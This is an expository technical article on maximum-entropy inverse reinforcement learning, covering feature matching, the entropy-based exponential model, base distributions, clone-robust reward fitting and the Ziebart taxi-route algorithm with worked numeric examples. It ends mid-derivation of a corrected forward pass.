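# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning from feature expectations

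## What problem does the method solve?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer what they want. Its inputs are a record of that behaviour, such as the routes a driver took over several months, and a list of measurable properties, such as miles of motorway and number of turns. Its output is one number per property, which measures how strongly that property counted for or against a route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) and fitted it to the trips of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Language modellers had used the same mathematics since the 1990s, and it applies just as well to a person who picks the better of two written answers.

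In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a score for each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Often nobody can write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver trades off distance to other cars, distance from the kerb, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but doubted that they could put a weight on each. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

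Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In his formulation, as relayed in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. The learner has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment.

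The obvious alternative is to copy the behaviour directly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. Memorising the expert's right turn at one junction doesn't tell the robot which way to go at a junction the expert never passed. But if the robot learns that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets the expert never used.

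### A route as a decision problem

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state. In Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh, each of the more than 300,000 states is a stretch of road, and an action is a move from one stretch to the next at a junction. The destination is a state where the trip ends and no further negative reward accrues.

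A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, here a trip from start to destination, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the observed person produced. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, or from a single state along it. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which measured miles driven by road type, by speed band and by number of lanes, and counted each kind of turn.

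The central assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the k features of state s, and w lists their weights. The learner is given the features but not the weights. Ziebart and colleagues also assumed that the weights are the same for every destination, so even trips to very different places provide evidence about the same weights.

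People vary their behaviour, so the learner works with averages. The feature expectation of a policy π is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

Averaging the same totals over the recorded trips gives an estimate of the driver's own feature expectation.

Suppose a commuter has three ways to work, and the learner records two features, with no discounting.

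| Route | Motorway miles | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 |
| Town | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 |

Over a hundred days the commuter takes the motorway route 60 times, the town route 40 times and the mixed route never. The observed averages are 6 motorway miles and 3.6 turns a day.

### Equal averages, equal reward

Abbeel and Ng's argument for matching these averages is short. Because an average of weighted sums is the weighted sum of the averages, the weights come outside the expectation:

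expected reward of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π ] = w · μ(π)

So the expected reward of a policy, w·μ(π), depends on the policy only through its feature expectation μ(π). If the learner's policy π̃ has the same feature expectation as the demonstrator's policy π_E, then w·μ(π̃) = w·μ(π_E) for every w, including the demonstrator's true weights. The learner therefore earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under those weights, without having to learn them.

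In the commuting example, a model that takes the motorway route on 20 days and the mixed route on 80 also averages 6 motorway miles and 3.6 turns a day. If the commuter values a motorway mile at +1 and a turn at −1, either pattern is worth an average of 2.4 a day. If the values are −1 and −2, either pattern is worth −13.2.

Near matches are nearly as good. Let the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and let the two feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other. Then

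|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Neither step requires the demonstrator to be good, so a policy that matches a poor driver is just as poor.

The guarantee rests on two conditions. One is that the features cover everything the reward depends on. If the commuter likes a bakery on the town route and no feature records bakeries, the model that never drives through town misses out on that reward even though both averages still match. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward in each state is w·φ(s) plus some leftover, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most a constant times the largest leftover in any state. The constant grows as γ approaches 1, so a small omission that recurs at every step can add up.

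The other condition is that the environment stays the same. A feature expectation depends on both the policy and the road network, so six motorway miles a day cannot serve as a target in a town without a motorway. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) contrasted their approach with feature matching on this point, because they wanted to learn from demonstrations on several maps and then plan on a new one. Planning on a new map requires weights that are at least approximately right, which the matching argument does not guarantee.

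Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin has shrunk to ε. A random mixture of the policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectation. The weights found along the way are a by-product. In a driving simulator, one of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and most of the resulting weights made intuitive sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who hit as many cars as possible.

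Another style was to drive on the right-hand verge and return to the road only to hit cars. The demonstrator spent 71% of the time on the verge and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane received a slightly higher weight (0.059) than the verge (0.056). The features for distance to the nearest car presumably made up the difference. Reading the two lane weights alone as a preference between lanes would therefore give the wrong answer for this driver.

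### What matching leaves open

A large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every behaviour then scores the same.

Less trivial cases make it even harder to interpret weights as preferences. A commuter who takes the motorway route every day might like motorways, or might dislike turns and have no feeling about motorways. Weights of −0.1 per motorway mile and −1 per turn would also explain the choice, because they give the motorway route a score of −3, the mixed route −4.5 and the town route −6. Although the commuter's choices are perfectly consistent, they do not determine even the sign of the motorway weight.

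Some of these differences are harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant never changes which behaviour is optimal. Other differences do change the optimal behaviour, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, where the learner would discover its mistake too late. More data of the same kind may not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

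Behaviour is also ambiguous, because many distributions over trajectories share one feature expectation. The commuter's 60/40/0 split and the model's 20/0/80 split do, and so does every split between them, since moving one day from the motorway route and one from the town route to the mixed route leaves the averages unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, because only a mixture of policies can then reproduce the averages, and many mixtures do. Any of these distributions serves Abbeel and Ng's purpose, since all earn the same reward, but their predictions differ a great deal. The chance that the commuter drives through town tomorrow is 40% under the commuter's split and zero under the model's.

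### Margins and inconsistent drivers

The early remedies went after the ambiguity in the reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues turned the idea into maximum-margin planning, which asks that each demonstration τᵢ outscore every other trajectory τ by a margin that grows with the difference between the two:

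minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (average of ζᵢ)

subject to w·f(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(τ) + L(τ, τᵢ) for every τ

Here f(τ) is the vector of feature totals along a trajectory. The loss L might count the stretches of road on τ that the demonstrator did not use. The slack ζᵢ allows a constraint to be violated, with a penalty weighted by C. All-zero weights no longer satisfy the constraints without slack, because they produce no margin. From just one demonstrated path on a satellite image, the method learned costs that led a planner to follow the roads in a new area. With a different demonstrated path, the planner kept to the trees.

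According to Ziebart and colleagues, maximum-margin planning struggles when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. This is common, because people are inconsistent or because the planning model captures only part of what they respond to. Gammelli and colleagues view maximum-margin planning more favourably, saying that slack lets it return informative weights in cases where Abbeel and Ng's margin step may return zeros.

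Slack does not always rescue it, as the commuter's 60/40 split shows. Let every wrong route count as a loss of 1, and let d be the reward of the motorway route minus that of the town route. The mixed route always scores halfway between. For small positive d, the closest rival on motorway days is the mixed route, which trails by d/2, so the slack is 1 − d/2. On town days the motorway route leads by d, and the slack is 1 + d. The average is

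0.6(1 − d/2) + 0.4(1 + d) = 1 + 0.1d

which is smallest at d = 0. Negative values of d cost more still. The smallest weights that give d = 0 are all zero, so the method finds no preference in a commuter who took the motorway route three times for every two trips through town. A different loss could change the answer. But maximum-margin planning has no means of expressing "six days in ten" in any case: Ziebart and colleagues note that it can predict a path and cannot give the path's probability. Ratliff and colleagues, for their part, set out to reproduce behaviour and took no position on whether a true reward lay behind it.

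### Entropy as the tie-breaker

Osa and colleagues describe a shift in the field from margins, popular in the early work, to entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. For a distribution p over trajectories it is

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

with the sum running over all trajectories. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and reaches its maximum, log N, when N trajectories are all equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that, among the distributions that agree with what is known, one should take the distribution with the highest entropy, on the grounds that it commits to the least beyond the known facts. Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to behaviour, with the observed feature averages as the known facts.

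These three splits of the commuter's days all average 6 motorway miles and 3.6 turns:

| Motorway | Town | Mixed | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 44% | 24% | 32% | 1.07 |

The last split has the highest entropy of any with those averages, so it is the maximum-entropy model. It predicts the mixed route on about a third of days, although the commuter never took it, because the two averages contain no evidence against it. Whatever kept the commuter off that route is missing from the feature list. For any set of features, the maximum-entropy model makes a trajectory's probability rise exponentially with a weighted sum of its features.

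## Why does matching averages lead to an exponential formula?

The exponential shape appears even with three routes and one feature. Suppose a driver can take a route with 0, 1 or 2 left turns, and the recorded trips average 0.5 left turns. The three route probabilities must add up to one and match that average, which leaves one free variable. If the two-turn route has probability t, the one-turn route has probability 0.5 − 2t and the route with no left turns has probability 0.5 + t, where t lies between 0 and 0.25.

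Raising t slightly moves probability from the one-turn route to the other two in equal parts. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three probabilities, entropy changes at the rate

dH/dt = 2 log p₁ − log p₀ − log p₂

Entropy peaks where this rate is zero, which happens when p₁/p₀ = p₂/p₁. Each additional left turn then multiplies the probability by the same factor, r. The observed average fixes r at 0.434, the positive solution of 3r² + r − 1 = 0. Its natural logarithm, −0.834, is the weight on left turns.

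| No left turns | One | Two | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.901 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.562 |

A nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm. All three distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the second and third each assign zero probability to a route.

### Deriving the formula

With many outcomes and many features the argument is the same. Let x stand for an outcome, such as a route or a written answer, f(x) for its k features, and f̄ for their observed averages. The problem is to

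maximise H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x)

subject to Σₓ p(x) fⱼ(x) = f̄ⱼ for each feature j, and Σₓ p(x) = 1

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. It then looks for the point where small changes in p no longer alter the total. Let wⱼ be the multiplier for feature j and c the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities add up to one:

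L = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ (Σₓ p(x) fⱼ(x) − f̄ⱼ) + c (Σₓ p(x) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to a single p(x) to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + w·f(x) + c = 0

and hence

log p(x) = w·f(x) + c − 1

p(x) = exp(c − 1) × exp(w·f(x))

The factor exp(c − 1) is the same for every outcome, so it can only serve to make the probabilities add up to one. This leaves

p(x) = exp(w·f(x)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₓ exp(w·f(x))

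Z(w) is the normalising constant. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) follows the same steps. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropy. The derivative of the entropy contains log p(x), which must balance the weighted sum of features contributed by the constraints, so solving for p(x) gives an exponential. The multipliers are the weights that are interpreted as preferences in inverse reinforcement learning.

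A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove a maximum. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof that needs no calculus. It uses the information inequality: for any distributions p and q, the average of −log q(x) under p is at least H(p), with equality only when q = p. Let p* be the exponential distribution with the right averages, and let p be any other distribution with those averages. Then

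H(p) ≤ −Σₓ p(x) log p*(x) = log Z(w) − w·f̄ = H(p*)

The middle step works because −log p*(x) is a constant minus a weighted sum of features. Its average under p therefore depends only on the feature expectations, which are the same for p and p*.

The proof assumes that suitable weights exist, but they don't if the driver never turned left. The observed mean is then 0, and the only matching distribution gives the zero-turn route probability 1. No finite weight produces that distribution, though increasingly negative weights come closer to it. Loosening the constraints slightly makes the weights finite. The problem has no solution if the averages contradict one another, but this can't happen when they all come from a single set of recorded trips.

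### The same weights from maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the more familiar way to fit a statistical model: choose the weights under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose the exponential formula is given and only w is unknown. The average log-likelihood of n recorded outcomes x₁, …, xₙ is

ℓ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ) = w·f̄ − log Z(w)

The data enter only through f̄. Differentiating log Z(w) with respect to wⱼ gives Σₓ fⱼ(x) exp(w·f(x)) / Z(w), which is the model's own expectation of feature j. The gradient is therefore observed minus expected features:

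∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = f̄ⱼ − Σₓ p(x) fⱼ(x)

It is zero exactly when the model matches the observed averages, so the two methods arrive at the same weights.

The second derivative of the log-likelihood ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. A weighted sum of features never has negative variance, so ℓ is concave and any peak is a global maximum. (Ziebart and colleagues call it convex, which is true of its negative.) For the three routes, a weight of 0 gives an expected one left turn per trip and a gradient of −0.5. A weight of −1 gives an expected 0.425 turns and a gradient of +0.075. The gradient is zero at a weight of −0.834, where the log-likelihood is −0.901, which equals minus the entropy of the fitted distribution.

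Prescher states the general theorem in *A Tutorial on the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* that if an exponential-family distribution matches the observed averages, it is both the unique maximum-entropy distribution and the unique maximum-likelihood one.

The maximum-entropy distribution is unique, but the weights that produce it may not be. For the commuter who chose among the motorway, town and mixed routes, motorway miles equal 15 minus 2.5 times the number of turns on every route, so the two features carry the same information. Any weights give the maximum-entropy split of 44% motorway, 24% town and 32% mixed if five times the motorway weight minus twice the turn weight equals 0.305. Weights of +0.061 per motorway mile and 0 per turn satisfy this, as do −0.1 and −0.402. The log-likelihood is the same everywhere on the line through these two solutions, so the data do not determine even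 the sign of the motorway weight.

The agreement between the two methods also does not show that people choose in the way the formula describes. Maximum likelihood finds the best member of whatever family the modeller supplies, so it cannot justify the choice of the exponential family. Prescher shows that if the family contains every distribution, the best member is the table of observed frequencies. For a driver whose trips split 75/0/25, those frequencies have an average log-likelihood of −0.562, well above the exponential model's −0.901.

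### Reasons for choosing the highest entropy

Jaynes originally argued that the distribution with the highest entropy assumes the least beyond the known facts. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he added an argument from counting.

If 100 trips include 50 left turns in total, a 62/26/12 split among the three routes can occur in roughly 1.5 × 10³⁷ different orders. This split is about as close to the maximum-entropy model as whole numbers of trips allow. A 50/50/0 split can occur in about 10²⁹ orders, and a 75/0/25 split in about 2 × 10²³. For a large number of trips M, the number of orders grows roughly as exp(M × H), so the split with the highest entropy can occur in vastly more orders than any clearly different split.

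Jaynes said that this count justifies a prediction only if the analysis includes all the constraints that actually operate. The count treats every sequence of routes as equally possible unless the averages exclude it, but a driver with a settled habit has already excluded most sequences. If the driver never takes the one-turn route over hundreds of trips, we should conclude that something besides the number of left turns matters. Jaynes thought the principle was most useful when it failed in this way, and cited the physics of around 1900 as an example. Maximum-entropy calculations based on average energy gave the wrong heat capacities because they left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

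Maximum entropy can also be defended as a forecasting strategy, without any claim about how often things happen. Suppose a forecaster who knows only the feature averages must announce probabilities q, and loses −log q(x) when x occurs, a penalty called log loss. Flemming Topsøe showed in the late 1970s that the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and Grünwald and Dawid later extended the result to other kinds of loss. In the version Topsøe favoured, the loss is the length of a codeword for x. Harremoës and Topsøe regard this coding game as more basic than the maximum-entropy principle, because looking for an optimal strategy in the game leads to the maximum-entropy distribution.

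| Forecast for 0, 1 and 2 left turns | Expected loss if the driver splits 50/50/0 | Expected loss if the driver splits 75/0/25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.330 | 0.670 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | infinite |

The exponential forecast has an expected loss of 0.901 under every distribution with a mean of 0.5 because, as the proof above shows, its loss is a constant minus a weighted sum of features. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.901 if the driver follows the maximum-entropy distribution. Its worst-case expected loss is therefore higher than the exponential forecast's, however well it does against some particular driver.

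This guarantee is precise but narrow. Grünwald and Dawid do not take a position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The guarantee also applies only to predictions, and does not ensure that w describes what the driver wants.

The exponential formula also depends on the choice of log loss. If the forecaster's penalty were instead the squared error between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, summed over the routes, the best worst-case forecast for the same driver would be 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083. Those probabilities fall linearly, by 0.25 with each turn. Dai and Du make the general point that, within a broad class of measures of distance from a starting distribution, only the one that corresponds to Shannon's entropy yields an exponential family. So the exponential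 formula suits a model that will be judged by the probability it gives to new behaviour, and someone with a different standard of success could reasonably use another formula.

### The answer depends on the list of outcomes

Suppose two routes are equally good and no feature distinguishes them. Maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose we redraw the map so that one road appears as two nearly identical lanes, each counted as a separate route. Each of the three routes then has probability 1/3, so that road's total probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though neither the driver nor the road has changed.

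When a feature does separate the routes, the model's averages must still match the data, so the weights change instead. In the left-turn example, suppose the map lists the two-turn route twice. The observed mean is still 0.5, but the factor per left turn, r, now solves 3r² + 0.5r − 0.5 = 0 and equals 1/3, so the weight moves from −0.834 to −1.099. The driver appears to dislike left turns more because the extra entry raises the number of left turns the model expects at any given weight, and a more negative weight is needed to bring that number back to 0.5.

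This matters for preference learning because the modeller always chooses the list. Ziebart and colleagues normalised over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, instead of all paths below a certain length, to save computation and limit the number of circular routes. The weights therefore depend on which paths count as reasonably good, as well as on what the taxi drivers did.

Ziebart and colleagues discuss an example much like the two lanes but draw the opposite conclusion. Three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A rival model, which picks one action at a time, gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each. They consider this a fault, partly because the return trip from B to A would have different probabilities. Their own model gives each path a third. But if the two overlapping paths differ only in their last few metres, 50/25/25 seems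 more sensible. On the Pittsburgh data, their model gave recorded trips a higher average log probability than the rival did (−6.85 against −7.91). That is good evidence for the model as a whole, but it doesn't settle how to count near-duplicate paths, because the two models also differ in other ways.

With continuous quantities, the choice of units can affect the probabilities, just as the choice of list can. Suppose we know only that a car covers a kilometre at between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. Spreading probability evenly over speed gives a 1/3 chance that the car travels below 40 kilometres an hour. Spreading it evenly over the time taken, from one to two minutes, gives a 1/2 chance.

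### Replacing the uniform starting point

The standard reply is to state the starting point openly. Choose a base distribution q, which says how likely each outcome would be in the absence of any feature averages. Then find the distribution that matches the averages and departs as little as possible from q, with departure measured by relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

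In the derivation, log p(x) − log q(x) takes the place of log p(x), and the result is

p(x) = q(x) exp(w·f(x)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₓ q(x) exp(w·f(x))

If q is uniform over N outcomes, the relative entropy equals log N − H(p), so minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. Plain maximum entropy is therefore the special case in which the base distribution is uniform. Prescher notes that the link with maximum likelihood carries over to relative entropy, with q held fixed while the weights vary. In work on language models, q is usually the output distribution of an existing model.

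A base distribution resolves the two-lane puzzle. When one road becomes two lanes, its base probability of 1/2 is split into 1/4 for each lane, so the road keeps its share. When the map lists the two-turn route twice, dividing the route's base probability between the two entries returns the weight to −0.834. The counting argument also holds with a base distribution q. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, characterises the sense in which q, conditioned on the observed averages, is close to the distribution with minimum relative entropy.

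The choice of q still has to be justified. Jaynes acknowledged that conclusions depend on it and regarded this as the principle's main shortcoming. He proposed using symmetry to choose q. If changing the units leaves a problem the same, it should leave the probabilities the same. For an unknown scale σ, such as the spread of a set of measurements, that requirement gives a density proportional to 1/σ. A road map or a collection of written answers has no obvious symmetry of this kind, so in practice q has to come from earlier data or from judgement.

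Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a way to construct the correction from the options themselves. *LESS is More* (2020) starts from an example in which a route has a 1/2 chance of being chosen, and the exponential formula cuts the chance to 1/4 when two more routes appear that closely resemble its rival. The corrected formula divides each option's score by the amount of similar company it has:

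p(x) ∝ exp(w·f(x)) / Σₓ′ s(x, x′)

Here s(x, x′) is a similarity between 0 and 1, and every option has similarity 1 to itself. If one road and two lanes have equal reward, and the lanes have similarity s to each other and none to the road, the road receives probability (1 + s)/(3 + s). This is 1/3 when the lanes have nothing in common (s = 0), 0.474 when s is 0.8, and 1/2 when they are identical (s = 1). The correction is a base distribution q(x) proportional to one over the sum of x's similarities to all options, including itself.

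In a user study for *LESS is More*, the corrected formula explained people's behaviour better than the uncorrected one.

The correction needs a measure of similarity, which can also be wrong. If it uses the same features as the reward, two routes with two left turns each count as duplicates even when they run through opposite ends of town. If it uses the path over the ground, two adjacent lanes count as near-duplicates even when only one is open to taxis. The modeller now has to decide which routes are similar instead of which routes to list, and the decision about similarity is usually easier to inspect.

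Near-duplicates also affect the reward models that developers use to train language models. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the usual procedure, in which annotators choose between two answers at a time and a regularised maximum-likelihood fit assigns each answer a reward. A duplicate changes how often each kind of comparison enters the fit. It doesn't inflate a normalising constant as in the route examples, because each choice involves only two answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an arbitrarily close copy of an existing answer can shift the fitted rewards by a non-negligible amount.

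This happens because the fit ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. 60% of annotators prefer romance to art, 60% prefer romance to food, and 75% prefer art to food. A mixed population of annotators can produce these percentages, but no single reward function can. Counting each description's comparison with itself as a tie (0.5), romance has an average win rate of 0.567 and art 0.550. Adding a copy of the food description raises romance to 0.575 and art to 0.600. Art now ranks first because the description it beats most often appears twice.

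Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then mostly splits the original's weight, and they prove that adding one barely changes the fitted rewards. They tested the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with the same model simulating three types of annotator. Adding near-copies moved the highest reward from romance to art under the standard fit but left the weighted fit roughly the same. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but they leave open how common it is in real data. Their proofs assume plenty of comparisons for every pair of answers, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. The weights also require someone to specify the space of possible answers and a distance between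 them, much as *LESS is More* requires a measure of similarity.

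## How are the weights computed from demonstrated behaviour?

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature averages minus the averages the model expects. The observed averages come from the recorded trips. The model's averages are a sum over every possible trajectory, and there are far too many to list because their number grows exponentially with the length of the trip. In a town laid out as a square grid, 20 blocks on a side, about 138 billion routes lead from one corner to the opposite corner without a detour.

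The same grid has only 840 block-long stretches of street, and Ziebart and colleagues built their algorithm on that difference. A trajectory's features are the sum of the features of the states along it, so the model's averages depend only on how often it visits each state:

Σ_τ p(τ) f(τ) = Σₛ D(s) φ(s)

Here D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s. One backward pass from the destination and one forward pass from the start compute D without listing complete routes.

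### Two passes over the road network

The backward pass computes a normalising constant Z(s) for every state, which is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from s to the destination. It sets Z to 1 at the destination and then works outwards:

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)

where r(s, a) is the reward for making move a from s, and s′ is where the move leads. Every route from s consists of one move followed by a route from s′, so a total worked out once at s′ serves all the routes that pass through it.

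The probability of each move is that move's share of the total:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′) / Z(s)

The forward pass places a probability of 1 on the starting state and lets it flow through the network according to these shares:

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) × P(a | s), summed over all moves that lead to s′

Adding up Dₜ over all time steps gives D. The last step moves the weights along the gradient, with a step size η, and the whole procedure repeats until the averages match:

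w ← w + η × (f̄ − Σₛ D(s) φ(s))

The three routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns can serve as a test. Suppose a driver at A can go straight on to B or turn left towards a junction C. From C, the driver can reach B by going straight on or turning left again. The observed average is 0.5 left turns, and the current weight is −1, so each left turn multiplies a route's score by exp(−1), or 0.368.

| Place | Z | Straight on | Left | Expected visits |
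|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| C | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.335 |
| A | 1 + 0.368 × 1.368 = 1.503 | 0.665 | 0.335 | 1 |

The expected number of left turns is 0.335 at A plus 0.335 × 0.269 at C, or 0.425 in total, so the gradient is +0.075. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −0.925, then −0.882, and converges to −0.834, the value the formula gave directly.

Real road networks contain loops, so the backward pass has to sweep over the map many times, and Ziebart and colleagues stop after a large fixed number of sweeps. The sum can diverge even when every move has a negative reward. For example, if a junction has two loops back to itself and each multiplies a route's score by 0.6, the routes that go round n times have a combined score proportional to 1.2ⁿ. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the sum converges at the best-fitting weights if the demonstrations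 all reach their destinations in a finite number of steps, but an optimiser may pass through weights where it diverges before reaching them. Even a finite Z can be too large for a standard floating-point number, which cannot hold exp(710), so programs usually store log Z instead.

### Whole routes against single moves

log Z(s) resembles the value of a state in ordinary planning, which is the reward of the best route from there. The difference is that log Z(s) takes in all the routes. That difference explains the disagreement between the maximum-entropy model and its action-by-action rival over three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch.

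The network above has that shape. If left turns carry no weight, Z is 2 at C and 3 at A. Two thirds of drivers therefore turn towards C and split equally there, so each route gets a third of all drivers. The rival model scores a move by the best route that follows it. Both moves at A score the same, so half the drivers go straight on and a quarter take each of the routes through C. Both models assign probabilities one move at a time, but only in the maximum-entropy model does a move's probability depend on how many good routes follow it.

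Ziebart and colleagues call the rival model's behaviour label bias, a term from research on labelling the items in a sequence. The rival model divides probability separately at each junction, so a path through a region with many branches ends up with less, and the best path may not be the most likely. For example, if the direct route has a reward of −1.1 and the two routes through C each have a better reward of −1, the rival model gives the direct route a probability of 47.5% and the other two 26.2% each. The maximum-entropy model gives the direct route 31.1% and the other two 34.4% each. A learner that fits the rival model to real choices has to distort its weights to compensate for the branching.

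The correction isn't free, since it depends on treating the two routes through C as separate options, which is the two-lane problem again.

### The Pittsburgh taxis

The taxi study compared the two models on real trips. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS positions from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the positions to their road map and split the record into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, to fit the weights and the other 7,403 for testing.

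Given the start and end of a test trip, each model had to name the likeliest route.

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest cost under the action model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

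The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure. Most of its lead over the fastest-route rule comes from learning weights at all, though. The action model's weights already recover 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points, and whole-route normalisation adds the last one. The advantage in probability is larger. A difference of 1.06 in average log probability means that a recorded trip was typically about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. (The paper's text describes these as training trips and its table as withheld ones.)

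The fitted weights can be read as time penalties. Ziebart and colleagues fixed motorway driving at 65 miles an hour and converted the weights for turns and road types into seconds. Each additional road segment carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds. The study pooled the trips of 25 drivers, so the weights describe the group rather than any individual. If one driver hated left turns and another didn't mind them, the weights would show a mild dislike.

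The normalising constants can also be used to predict where a driver is going. If a cab has driven from A to B, the probability of a destination is, by Bayes' theorem, proportional to its prior probability times Z from B divided by Z from A, where both constants are computed for routes ending at that destination. Driving west makes this ratio small for any destination in the east. For trips to one of five places around the city, the model's predictions improved as more of the route became available.

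### An error in the published algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) prove in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm does not always compute the intended averages. Their counterexample is an environment in which the starting state is random and every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published forward pass gives all states the same number of visits, whatever the reward. But under the exponential formula, trajectories that pass through high-reward states are more probable, so those states must have more visits.

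Suppose two states have rewards of log 3 and 0. Each visit to the better state triples a trajectory's probability, so the formula puts 75% of visits there, while the published algorithm puts 50%. The algorithm's forward pass gives more weight to actions with good prospects but leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged, whereas the formula also shifts those probabilities toward better outcomes. No real agent could spend 75% of its time in the better state here, which casts doubt on the formula in random environments, not on the proof. The proof also covers a version that Ziebart and colleagues revised in 2010. Snoswell and colleagues report that the original authors confirmed the calculation was approximate.

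The correction weights each partial trajectory by the probability of its chance events times exp(reward). Let αₜ(s) be the total weight of all partial trajectories that arrive in s at time t, and βₜ₊₁(s′) the total weight of all continuations from s′. The probability that the model moves from s to s′ by action a at time t is then

αₜ(s) × T(s′ | s, a) exp(r) × βₜ₊₁(s′) / Z

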